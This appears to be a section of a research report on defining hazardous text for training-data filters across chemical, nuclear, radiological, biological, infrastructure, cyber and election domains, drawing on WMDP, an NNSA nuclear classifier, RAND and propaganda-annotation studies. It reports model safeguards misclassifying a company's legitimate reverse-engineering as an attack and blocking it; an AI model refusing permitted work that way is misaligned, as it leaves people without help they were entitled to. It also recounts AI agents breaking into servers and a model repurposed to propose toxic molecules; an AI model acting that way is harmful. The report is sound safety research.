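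*Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2023), an early study of filtering in chemistry, dealt with a harder version of the new-compound problem. It considered models that predict a molecule's properties from its structure. The study responded to an experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and new compounds with even higher predicted toxicity. For safety reasons, nobody made the new compounds to test the predictions.

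Campbell and colleagues argued that deleting the known toxic molecules from a dataset might not be enough, since a good model can extrapolate from the molecules that remain. They proposed adding random errors to the sensitive part of the data instead. If y is a molecule's true property, f(x) is the model's prediction from its structure x, and s is 1 for sensitive molecules and 0 for the rest, the aim is

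E[(f(x) − y)² | s = 1] ≫ E[(f(x) − y)² | s = 0].

The average squared error should be much larger for sensitive molecules than for harmless ones. This error comes from bias, which is how far predictions are wrong on average, and variance, which is how much they scatter when the training data change. The researchers expected errors in the recorded property values to add mainly variance, and errors in the molecular structures to add both.

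They tested this on a simple curve, on artificial data from a small neural network, and on real measurements of lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fatty substances rather than water). Altering the structures worked as intended, but altering only the property values had too little effect. On the artificial data, altering structures worsened the sensitive predictions more than deletion did. On the real molecules, though, deletion "does well in general", and the main advantage of adding errors was that researchers could adjust the strength.

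The result is mildly encouraging for filtering, but it is weak evidence about chemical weapons because the study used lipophilicity as a harmless stand-in and did not test toxicity. The models were also small and predicted a single number, whereas a language model can combine pharmacology, pesticide research and general chemistry from millions of documents.

The nearest equivalent with text has done poorly so far. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then mixed them into the data used late in the training of filtered models. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on the questions they were meant to fail. They suspected that even false biology had made the models better at guessing the answers.

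For chemical text, a list of compounds is best used to find documents worth examining. Someone still has to decide whether each document explains how to make or use a weapon, and the rule has to describe that content in terms that also cover unlisted compounds.

### Nuclear: information that is secret by law

US law comes closer to defining dangerous text in the nuclear domain than in the chemical, biological or radiological ones. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a class of information called Restricted Data, and the 1954 act that replaced it kept the category. Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials they require, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what officials have declassified. Lawyers call it "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works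 it out, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them.

The government tried to enforce this in 1979, when it won a court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The author said he had pieced it together from unclassified sources, which makes the case an example of the aggregation problem. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no appeals court decided whether such a ban was constitutional.

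Officials have guides that specify, topic by topic, which nuclear information is classified. Labellers need this kind of detail, but much of the guidance is itself classified, and only people with security clearances may read it. If cleared experts labelled a large set of public web pages, readers could use the official labels to learn which of many published claims are correct. For the same reason, the Department of Energy tells its staff not to confirm or deny classified information that appears in public.

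A developer without access to the guides can still remove all text about weapon design. This would also remove a lot of history and physics, and the developer could not know whether the rule covered the most important details.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, found a way to share some of the expertise without revealing secrets. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models for nuclear risks in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and, to avoid exposing users' conversations, tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts based on examples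 from NNSA. NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and the two organizations repeated the process to improve its precision.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed harmful prompt. These misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful.

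That leaves few harmless prompts on which to measure false alarms. If there were 300 prompts in total, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would have a one-in-five chance of flagging none of them. In real use, if 100 of 10,000 nuclear conversations were harmful, the same classifier would catch about 95 of those and wrongly flag about 198 harmless ones.

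The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real conversations. News from the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because nobody had designed those prompts around the classifier. Anthropic called the classifier effective in practice but gave no count of real detections or false alarms.

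The classifier judges conversations, and Anthropic has not reported using it on a training corpus. News would probably cause more problems in a corpus, which may contain decades of reporting on nuclear programmes, treaties and crises. A filter that misclassified this reporting as weapons advice would leave the model without knowledge of much of modern history. The second system could help with conversations because related ones provide context, but a filter usually has to judge a web page on its own.

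The two organisations' way of working could carry over more easily. Government experts could write indicators for documents, and a developer could test a filter on artificial documents that the experts had checked. Outsiders could then measure how well the filter followed the experts' labels, but they would have to trust the experts that the labels were right.

### Radiological: almost no work on text

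A radiological weapon harms people by spreading radioactive material or exposing them to it, without a nuclear explosion. The material could come from ordinary equipment, since hospitals, sterilisation plants and oil companies use radioactive sources. The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts sources into five categories by comparing each source's activity, or rate of radioactive decay, with the level that could cause severe injury if the source were not kept under control.

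A hospital can use this to decide how carefully to guard a machine, but a document has no radioactivity to measure. A rule for text would need to specify which information about radioactive sources is dangerous. Some of that information would probably be about where the sources are and how well their owners protect them, which is closer to critical infrastructure than to laboratory science.

There is little published work to build on. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) observed in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* that evaluations of language models concentrate on biology at the expense of chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. The WMDP benchmark has no radiological or nuclear questions, although its full name refers to weapons of mass destruction. O'Brien and colleagues filtered only for biology, and the NNSA classifier is about nuclear weapons. A developer who reports having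 filtered "CBRN" text may therefore have a detailed rule for one of the four categories and very little for another.

### Why export controls do not supply a line

Export-control law covers technical information about all four kinds of weapon, which makes it a candidate for a common rule. The two main sets of US regulations are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items, and the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under either set, a company may need a licence to send certain technical information abroad or share it with a foreign national in the United States.

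Both sets exempt information that is already public. The Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to unclassified information released without limits on its further spread, and the arms regulations exclude information in the public domain. Exceptions include some encryption software, and posting controlled military data online without permission does not clearly make it exempt.

Most of a training corpus is text that anyone could already read, so export rules exempt nearly all of it. A description of a production process might need a licence while it sits in a company's files but not once it appears in a journal, even though a model would learn the same thing from it either way. Export rules control whether private information is made public, but a filter works on text that is already public.

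The rules are more useful to people about to publish something new. WMDP, for example, had its questions assessed against both sets of regulations before release.

### WMDP: replacing the hazard with a proxy

Researchers who study filtering need a definition they can publish, share and test, which official definitions do not provide. Publishing a collection of truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses questions about proxy knowledge instead.

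The WMDP Benchmark divides knowledge into three levels: general biology or computing, which a model should keep; specialist knowledge; and knowledge that would directly help someone build a weapon. Its questions come from the second level, on the theory that a model without that knowledge would also lack most of the third. They cover knowledge that comes before a hazardous step, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. For example, research that enhances known pathogens is a precursor to developing new ones, so a model that knows nothing about the first should struggle with the second.

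The six categories for biology come from a model of how an attack might develop: having the idea, designing the agent, building it, testing it, learning from the results and releasing it.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Dual-use virology | Advanced knowledge of viruses with both medical and harmful uses |
| Bioweapons and bioterrorism | Past weapons programmes and attacks |
| Reverse genetics and easy editing | Reconstructing and altering viruses |
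| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Published research that made pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease |
| Viral vector research | Viruses that scientists use to carry genes into cells |
| Expanding access | Ways in which more people could obtain dangerous agents, including ways around existing controls |

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, which are all multiple choice with four possible answers. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and two more judged whether each biology and chemistry question gave away sensitive information. The work cost over $200,000, or roughly $50 a question. Li and colleagues describe a set of 4,157 questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) puts the public release at 3,668 questions.

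The team also tested the proxy using 122 biology questions it had removed as too sensitive to publish. It gave two language models the public and withheld questions, before and after training them to lose the kind of knowledge the public questions cover. Each model scored about the same on both sets, and its scores on both fell together. This suggests that the proxy also reflects at least a little of the more dangerous knowledge. But both sets came from the same project and used the same format, so the test cannot show that a model that fails them would be useless to someone trying to make a weapon.

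Training a filter requires examples of whole documents, not only questions. For biology, Li and colleagues collected two sets of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The forget set, which represents what a model should not know, contains 24,453 papers that they describe as the ones used to generate the questions. The retain set contains 66,360 papers on general biology and excludes the forget papers and any that matched a list of keywords for the six categories.

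Anyone who uses these sets in effect defines a hazardous biology paper as one that resembles the papers in the forget set. It is hard to tell why a particular paper has its label. The forget set has about 16 papers for every biology question, so the team presumably gathered many of them by topic. O'Brien and colleagues, who built their filters from these sets, noted that the WMDP team had not shared its keyword list or said which papers were used for which questions. Anyone who thinks a paper is in the wrong set has no written rule to check it against.

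### What is lost when the proxy becomes the definition

The proxy contains judgements that other experts might not share. Viral vectors account for more than a fifth of the biology questions (345 of 1,520). Doctors use these vectors in gene therapy, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that the research has significant benefits. They included it because they thought wide public access to the knowledge would do little good and could do harm. This choice is defensible for a benchmark, but a developer who removes everything resembling the forget set makes the same choice, perhaps without noticing, for every medical student and gene-therapy laboratory that uses the model.

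The WMDP paper suggests that a model could lose its knowledge of past biological weapons programmes without becoming much worse at biology or at developing countermeasures. That may be right, but historians, journalists and arms-control officials need that knowledge too. The US government's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research would not cover this history, or vectors, simply because of their subject. Only one of the six categories, enhanced pathogens, closely matches that definition, so "high-risk biology" can mean quite different things in government policy and in a filtering experiment.

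Some of the most dangerous knowledge is deliberately missing from the public data. Li and colleagues left out additional material on releasing pandemic agents, for example, because publishing it would have been risky. They also removed every question that an expert flagged as sensitive. These decisions were responsible, but they make the public definition less detailed for more dangerous material. A classifier may recognise the missing material because it resembles the rest, and the result with the withheld questions gives some reason to hope so, but a developer cannot confirm this with the public data.

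The proxy knowledge also overlaps with ordinary virology, and separating the two takes more care than Li and colleagues achieved in their unlearning experiment. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to unlearn the proxy knowledge, its score on college biology barely changed, from 65.3% to 64.6%, but its score on a virology test fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The method was partly responsible, because it used general encyclopedia text as its example of what to keep, and that text gave little indication of where acceptable virology ended. Li and colleagues had prepared a biology retain set for this purpose but found that unlearning worked better without it.

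The WMDP paper treats its chemistry questions as useful for measuring what a model knows, but does not attempt unlearning for chemistry because removing the knowledge might not be worth the damage to the model's general abilities. Nearly a third of the chemistry questions, 130 of 412, test general knowledge of the materials and their properties. Lists of controlled substances run into the same difficulty, because much of what a weapon-maker needs to know is ordinary chemistry.

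Biology therefore has the most complete public rule of the four CBRN categories, and that rule consists mainly of two sets of papers. As O'Brien and colleagues pointed out, both sets are almost entirely scientific writing, although the same knowledge could appear in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam. A filter could match every label in both sets and still keep a forum post that explains a dangerous step in plain language, because neither set contains similar text. The benchmark also has weaknesses as a test of a model's knowledge. A developer who uses WMDP both to define hazardous biology and to check that a model lacks it will miss anything hazardous that the benchmark doesn't cover.

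## Writing the rule for critical infrastructure

A rule for critical infrastructure is harder to write than one for biology because critical infrastructure is a collection of things rather than a field of science. It includes power stations, pipelines, waterworks, telephone networks and anything else whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health. The single label covers texts that could help an attacker in very different ways.

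Building Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, took three kinds of knowledge. Its makers needed general skill at attacking software to get it onto Windows computers. They needed engineering knowledge of control systems (the computers and instruments that run industrial equipment) to interfere with Siemens controllers. They also needed facts about a particular uranium enrichment plant in Iran, because Stuxnet did its damage only where machines were arranged as they were at that plant.

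| Kind of text | Example | Who mostly reads it | Most suitable test of hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about a facility | A site's security plan | Its operator, regulators, firefighters | What the text adds to what is easy to find |
| Control-system engineering | A manual for programming pump controllers | Engineers, technicians, students | Usable detail, applied narrowly |
| Attacking software | A notice about a flaw in a web server | Administrators, programmers | Measured effect on a trained model |

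Subject matter would be a poor test for any of them. A classifier that flagged words like "substation", "valve" and "password" would remove planning applications, engineering courses and much of what people have written about computers.

### Official categories for facts about facilities

US law has several categories of sensitive infrastructure information, some specific to one sector, such as transport or nuclear power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission and gas pipelines between states, protects "critical energy infrastructure information". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) defines this as "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" about existing or planned infrastructure. The information must also give details of energy production or transport,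 be potentially useful for planning an attack, be exempt from release under freedom of information law, and give more than the infrastructure's general location.

A company that files such information with the Commission has to mark the sensitive parts, justify the marking and, where feasible, supply a public version without them. Each designation lasts up to five years, and the Commission can renew it. Even if a designation lapses, the Commission keeps the information from the public until an official decides that it no longer qualifies. Outsiders who want the full document usually have to explain why they need it and sign a non-disclosure agreement. An official then weighs their need against the information's sensitivity. But a landowner whose property a project would cross can get detailed drawings of the route without signing anything.

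A broader category, "protected critical infrastructure information", covers security information that companies and local governments voluntarily give to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006), submitters must certify that the information is "not customarily in the public domain". The government promises confidentiality so that owners will report their weaknesses.

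The EU's *Council Directive 2008/114/EC* (2008) defined a similar term, "sensitive critical infrastructure protection related information", as facts that, "if disclosed", someone could use to plan and carry out the disruption or destruction of an installation. The directive applied to energy and transport until *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022) replaced it in October 2024. Even while it was in force, a developer could not have used it to find out which sites mattered most, because member states had to classify both the selection criteria and the identities of the selected sites.

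All of these categories control when people who hold private information may disclose it, and the rules on protected information apply only to people authorised to handle it. Whether a document belongs to either of these US categories also depends on where it has been filed or published. An engineering drawing can become protected when a pipeline company files it with the Commission, but if a contractor had already posted the same drawing on its website, the copy in a web crawl would not be protected. Export controls fail as a filtering rule for much the same reason.

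Regulators' public documents are therefore unlikely to be the main problem, since companies have usually removed the sensitive parts. A filter would mostly target material that escaped this process, such as leaked plans, files uploaded by mistake, and material from countries with looser rules.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had this kind of document in mind when they built *ROK-FORTRESS*, a safety test for language models in English and Korean. Of its 1,235 tasks, 94 ask for sensitive facts about military sites or infrastructure. These have their own category because a model that refuses to explain how to do something dangerous may still answer what looks like an encyclopedia question. The scoring gives a secret facility's coordinates the highest of three weights, the same as instructions for turning a chemical or biological agent into a weapon. The benchmark tests a model's answers,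 so it can reveal that a model has memorised something it shouldn't have, but it offers no method for finding the source document before training.

The legal wording "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" is still a reasonable first draft of an instruction to labellers, and the exclusion of general locations would keep millions of harmless pages from being flagged. It is hard to decide, though, which specific details matter when all of them are already public.

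### How few public datasets RAND found useful to an attacker

US officials faced that question after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when agencies had to decide quickly and with little guidance which maps and data to take off their websites. The research organisation RAND studied the problem in *Mapping the Risks* (2004) for the government agency that produces intelligence from maps and satellite images.

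RAND first worked through a series of imagined attacks to see what information each would require. Choosing a target requires little information, and anyone can easily find it, such as the location of an airport or a dam. Planning an attack requires current details of a site's layout, weak points and security, which public sources rarely contain. Attackers could often get better information by visiting the site, and if they lacked a detail, they could change their method or target.

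The researchers then searched more than 5,000 federal websites for geospatial data, meaning any information tied to a place, from satellite images to written descriptions. They found 465 programmes and offices that published it and picked out 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details. RAND proposed judging such data in three steps:

1. **Usefulness:** would the data help someone choose a target or plan an attack?
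2. **Uniqueness:** would an attacker have trouble getting the same information from other sources or by direct observation?
3. **Public benefit:** would the security gained by restricting the data be worth more than the loss to people who use it?

| Result | Share of the 629 datasets | Number of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful to an attacker | Under 6% | At most 37 |
| Potentially useful and unique | Under 1% | At most 6 |
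| Critical, so that an attack would be impossible without it | None | 0 |

Agencies had already withdrawn or password-protected the few datasets that were both useful and unique. RAND did not count how many of these would also have passed the third test. It noted that nobody had produced a thorough, accepted study of the value of public access to such data, so officials had to rely on judgement.

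The share of sensitive material in federal data as a whole was probably even lower, because the researchers had chosen the datasets that looked most suspicious. When sensitive material is this rare, a filter produces many false alarms. A classifier that caught all 6 sensitive datasets and wrongly flagged only 2% of the other 623 would flag about 18, of which two-thirds would be harmless. The proportion of false alarms would be far higher on the open web, where nobody has preselected the documents.

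The study is limited as a guide to training data because RAND excluded new information that someone might create by combining sources, although it acknowledged that an attacker could gain from doing so. This omission matters more for a language model, which learns from all the sources together.

The uniqueness test also works differently for a developer. An agency gains little by hiding a fact that ten other websites publish, because it cannot make them take it down. A developer can remove all eleven copies from its own corpus. Keeping them might be acceptable if an attacker could find the fact just as easily without the model, but it would be harder to accept if the model could compare hundreds of facilities and pick out the weakest, which would take a person weeks. RAND made an exception of this kind for data that reveal little-known choke points in a power grid or telephone network.

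### A federal procedure, applied to a school visit

The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) turned similar tests into a 14-step decision procedure, drawing on RAND's analysis and earlier work by a council of state mapping officials. The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025), a guide for airports, still offers the procedure as a model.

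An organisation first asks whether it created the data. If it did, it asks RAND's three questions in order and can publish the data as soon as one answer favours publication. If none does, it should see whether it can remove or blur the sensitive part and publish the rest. Restricting access is the last resort. The guidelines don't count a facility's existence or general layout as sensitive. They focus on "very specific and timely information", such as a site's shift changes or the position of an unsecured valve.

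Suppose a town council has written a guide for school groups visiting its waterworks. The council would judge the guide's contents under the guidelines as follows.

| What the guide contains | Useful to an attacker? | Unique? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address and a plan of the main buildings | No: existence and general layout do not count | Not needed | Publish |
| Last year's total use of treatment chemicals | No: a yearly total reveals much less than a daily inventory | Not needed | Publish |
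| The number of homes the works supplies | Possibly: it indicates how important the site is | No: the council's budget gives the same number | Publish |
| The hours when staff switch off the indoor alarms for tours | Yes: it reveals a security routine | Yes: nobody could see this from outside | Weigh the benefit |

Visitors don't need to know about the alarms, so the security risk outweighs the benefit. The council has the authority to change its own guide, so it can delete that one sentence. It then checks the new version from the fourth step onwards, finds nothing else to protect and publishes it.

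The same procedure gives a different result for a developer who finds the original guide in a web crawl. The developer did not create the guide, so the procedure ends at the second step, which is to follow any instructions that came with the data and, if there are none, presume that no restrictions apply. The sentence about the alarms stays in the corpus, and may remain there even after the council corrects its website, because a crawl keeps the version it copied.

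If the developer ignored this and went straight to the three questions, a labeller could answer the usefulness question by seeing that the sentence describes a security routine. To answer the uniqueness question, the labeller would have to search for every other source, as RAND's researchers did when they looked through more than 2,000 non-federal websites for alternatives to federal data. A developer could do that for a few hundred documents but not for millions. To answer the third question, the labeller would have to know who uses the document and for what. In practice, a rule for facility facts would have to rely on what is visible in the text, such as whether it combines a named site with a weakness, a security measure or a time.

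In its guidelines, the Federal Geographic Data Committee also told organisations to consult police and security specialists, but warned that these specialists may overestimate the risk and are unlikely to consider how much other information is available. If a developer had only security specialists label infrastructure documents, a classifier trained on those labels could learn the same bias. To measure that bias, the developer would have to get engineers and map users to label some of the same documents.

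### Engineering knowledge of control systems

RAND found that the detailed information needed to attack an industrial site comes mostly from sources such as engineering textbooks and people who know how that type of plant works. This makes filtering difficult, because the texts that would most help an attacker are often the same ones used to train the people who run the plant.

The test of usable detail helps to separate a history of chemical weapons from a recipe, but it is less useful for critical infrastructure because nearly everything in a controller manual is an instruction. Technicians need to know how to change a pump's speed, override a sensor during maintenance and restart a system after a fault, and each of those steps could do damage at the wrong moment. Asking what the text adds to easily found information does not help either, because manufacturers publish manuals for their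 customers and universities teach the principles.

A rule that targeted descriptions of failure would catch documents that engineers write mainly to prevent failures. In a hazard and operability study, a common method in the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if there were too much flow, too little, none at all, or flow in the wrong direction. The team then lists the ways the plant could go wrong and the safeguards against each. Accident investigators publish similar information about real disasters so that other operators can avoid repeating them. A model trained without such reports would be worse at helping an engineer notice a misplaced safety valve.

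A workable rule would keep documents about control-system engineering by default. It would remove a document only if it explains, in enough detail to follow, how to defeat the protections on a type of equipment and cause a dangerous failure, without also explaining how to prevent that failure. Labellers would still disagree about some documents, particularly conference papers in which researchers demonstrate an attack to persuade a manufacturer to fix a weakness. But the disputed documents would be few enough for specialists to read individually.

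This rule would leave most of the relevant engineering knowledge in the model. Removing it would mean losing a large part of electrical, chemical and mechanical engineering, which would be hard to justify when an attacker could learn the same material from a textbook. This may also help explain why the experts surveyed in 2024 expected less from data curation for critical infrastructure than for CBRN.

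### Knowledge of attacking software

Programmers and administrators share a lot of text about software flaws. When a researcher finds a flaw, they usually report it privately to the company that makes the program. The company prepares a fix, then publishes a notice with the affected versions, the severity of the flaw and instructions for users. An administrator can act on the notice the same day, while an attacker still has to work out how to exploit the flaw and find a system whose owner has not installed the fix.

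Defenders have less of an advantage in infrastructure. A power station or waterworks may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can update a controller, and some equipment is so old that its manufacturer no longer issues fixes. The notice remains useful to attackers throughout that time, but operators also need it to know which machines to isolate from the network while they wait.

Removing notices from a training corpus would do little about new flaws, because a model has not learned about flaws that researchers announce after its training data end. A user who wants help with one of those, for good or bad reasons, has to supply the notice or let the model search for it.

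Security manuals have a similar mixture of uses. Many teach penetration testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to break into its own systems and report how they did it. The specialists follow much the same steps as a criminal would, but under a contract with the organisation. A labeller cannot tell from a manual's text whether its readers have such a contract.

A more basic doubt about filtering here is whether the skill comes from security texts at all. Finding a security flaw, like ordinary debugging, requires reading code and noticing where it could behave differently from what its author intended. A model trained on millions of programs and their corrections gets a lot of practice at this, even if no document mentions an attack. Anthropic's unconfirmed claim that distillation can pass on cyber capabilities would fit this explanation.

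Some of the knowledge an attacker needs is more specialised. For instance, the communication formats that industrial controllers use are much less common in public code than those of the web, and a model might know little about their weaknesses if a filter removed the relevant papers. Filtering could therefore have little effect on the model's ability to attack an ordinary website but a larger effect on its ability to attack an unusual controller.

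Measuring a filter's effect is the most suitable test because the disagreement is about what a model would be able to do. A developer could train two models on the same corpus, removing the security texts for one of them, then ask both models factual questions about known attacks and have them look for flaws in unfamiliar programs. If the filtered model did worse on the questions but found flaws just as well, the filter would have removed facts and terminology but not the skill.

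The WMDP benchmark covers the factual half of such an experiment. More than half of its questions are about cybersecurity, and they follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to what an intruder does after getting in. Its multiple-choice questions can show whether a model recognises a technique, but a model that recognises it may be unable to carry it out.

To accompany the questions, the WMDP team built a cybersecurity corpus by searching for keywords on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and collecting passages. This corpus is a weaker basis for a definition than the biology set, in which every document is at least a scientific paper on a related subject. A keyword search finds tools that administrators use to scan their own networks as readily as tools that criminals use to scan other people's, and sometimes both groups use the same tool. The team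 also built the corpus for unlearning, and successful unlearning would not show what a model would fail to learn if the text were left out of its training data from the start.

None of the main filtering experiments measured whether a model trained without texts about software attacks is worse at attacking software. They dealt with biology, toxic text and harmless stand-ins such as Korean. The prediction that filtering would do little in this area is plausible but untested.

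The harm to defenders is easier to see because safeguards on finished models have already caused it. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified its attempts at reverse engineering (taking a program apart to work out how it operates) as an attempted attack and blocked them.

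CBS does not describe the requests or say how many the safeguards blocked, so the episode cannot show how often such mistakes happen. But those safeguards could at least be applied to an actual request, whereas a training-data filter has to classify a page before anyone has made one. The investigators could also switch to open-weight models that did not block the work. Switching would not have helped if the developers of those models had successfully filtered the knowledge that reverse engineering requires out of the training data.

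## Writing the rule for democratic processes

Text that could harm democratic processes is mostly ordinary political speech. A filter could target four kinds of such text, and each closely resembles text that most people would want a model to learn from.

| Possible target | Example | Legitimate text that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about voting | A post with the wrong polling day | A fact-check that quotes the post; an old page that was right when it appeared |
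| Propaganda | An article from a website that a government secretly runs | A history book that reprints the article; a heated editorial |
| Accounts of influence operations | A description of how a network of fake accounts worked | Journalism and research, which are where most such descriptions appear |
| Texts that teach persuasion | A guide to changing voters' minds | A campaign manual, a charity's fundraising guide or a course in rhetoric |

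A developer might remove such text to keep the model from repeating falsehoods or a government's slant to users who trust it, or to keep it from helping someone manipulate voters. The evidence so far suggests that filtering can help with the first problem but can do very little about the second.

### False statements about voting

In 2019, the sentence "you do not need photo ID to vote at a polling station" was true in England and false in Northern Ireland. It became false in England in 2023, when a new law took effect. A labeller who finds the sentence on a crawled page has to know which part of the United Kingdom it refers to and when the author wrote it, and many pages give neither. If the labeller goes by today's law, the filter will delete pages that were accurate when published and still correctly describe the 2019 election.

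Fact-checks also complicate filtering because they repeat the false claim. Suppose a claim appears in a thousand posts and ten fact-checks. A classifier trained to recognise it may remove all ten fact-checks, because they state it clearly, and miss a hundred posts that word it loosely. A model trained on the remaining data would then learn the false claim without the correction.

Even a perfect filter would do little to stop deliberate deception of voters, because a person or a model can make up a wrong election date without having read one. Training data also usually end before officials publish the details of the next election, so most false statements about it will not be in the corpus.

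### How well annotators agree about propaganda

A common definition of propaganda, from 1938, is opinion or action "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions of other individuals or groups". This is broad enough to include every election leaflet and most sermons. Researchers who want usable labels have therefore broken propaganda down into techniques, such as loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear.

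For *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues had professional annotators read 451 news articles and mark every passage that used one of 18 propaganda techniques. The researchers had first tried paying members of the public, but found that people rarely recognised propaganda when they agreed with it. The professionals worked in pairs, marking the same articles independently and then meeting a third person to settle the final labels.

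To measure agreement, researchers usually compare the disagreement they observe, D_o, with the disagreement they would expect if the annotators had worked at random, D_e:

agreement = 1 − D_o / D_e

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) and Krippendorff's alpha (α) apply this idea to items that people sort into categories. Da San Martino and colleagues used a version called gamma (γ), which suits passages of text. Gamma pairs the two annotators' marked passages as closely as possible, then counts a disagreement wherever paired passages differ in position or label, or a passage is left unpaired.

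Later projects have repeated the exercise in other settings. In *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) extended the corpus to 536 articles for a public competition and reduced the list to 14 techniques. *ProBel* (2026) covers 23 techniques in Arabic and English. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023) covers posts that mix two languages. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), annotators judged only whether each of 200 whole articles was propaganda.

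| Task | Whose labels the researchers compared | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding passages (2019 corpus) | Two independent annotators | γ | 0.30 and 0.34 |
| Finding passages and naming the technique (2019 corpus) | Two independent annotators | γ | 0.24 and 0.28 |
| Finding passages and naming the technique (2020 corpus) | Each annotator and the final labels | γ | 0.6 on average |
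| Finding passages (*ProBel*) | Each annotator and the final labels | γ | 0.546 Arabic, 0.535 English |
| Naming techniques in social media posts | Two annotators | α | 0.76 |
| Judging whole articles | Two annotators | κ | 0.81 |

The 0.6 agreement score from the 2020 competition measures how closely each annotator matched final labels that the same annotator had helped to decide. Two people working independently on the original corpus agreed only about half as well.

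Most of the disagreement came from passages that one annotator had missed. The 2019 corpus had 11,122 passages that only one of the two annotators had marked, and the team kept 5,921 of them (53%) after discussion. A lone labeller following the same instructions would therefore miss many passages that a second reader could persuade them to include.

The three measures count disagreement differently, and Da San Martino and colleagues describe gamma as a pessimistic one, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, people seem to agree much more about whether an article is propaganda than about which sentences make it so. This helps filtering, since a filter normally keeps or removes whole documents. But a sample with few borderline articles will produce a high agreement score whatever the definition, and a web corpus contains many of them. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives*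 (2024), in which 51 people in six teams labelled news posts for propaganda, reported variable results and attributed them to the subjectivity of the task.

High agreement between annotators would not show that their labels were right. If people tend to overlook propaganda they agree with, annotators with similar politics could agree almost perfectly while missing the same propaganda. To check for this, a developer would have to recruit annotators with opposing views and compare their labels on the same articles.

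Labelling the techniques a text uses does not avoid this problem, because honest writers use them too. The examples in the 2020 paper include a World Health Organization statement calling the coronavirus "Public Enemy Number 1" (name-calling) and lines from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech (repetition). A filter that removed documents with many such passages would remove some of the best political speeches in the corpus.

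Da San Martino and colleagues warned that propaganda outlets also publish accurate articles, partly to build credibility, and that respectable outlets sometimes publish propaganda. Many teams label outlets instead of articles to save work, and this can mislabel individual articles.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful figure for labels of truth and falsehood. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of political claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so it would be just as high if the model had scored every claim 20 points lower than the fact-checkers did. A filter that removed everything below 50 would then also remove claims that the fact-checkers had rated between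 50 and 70. The figure also doesn't show how often two fact-checkers would agree with each other.

### Whether removing text would make a model less persuasive

In that study, Hackenburg and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what makes language models persuasive. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

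| What the researchers changed or compared | Difference in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing for pretraining | +1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | +3.50 |
| Open models: a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies | +2.32 |
| Open models: further training on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) |
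| A prompt to supply facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 |
| Information about the individual user | +0.43 |

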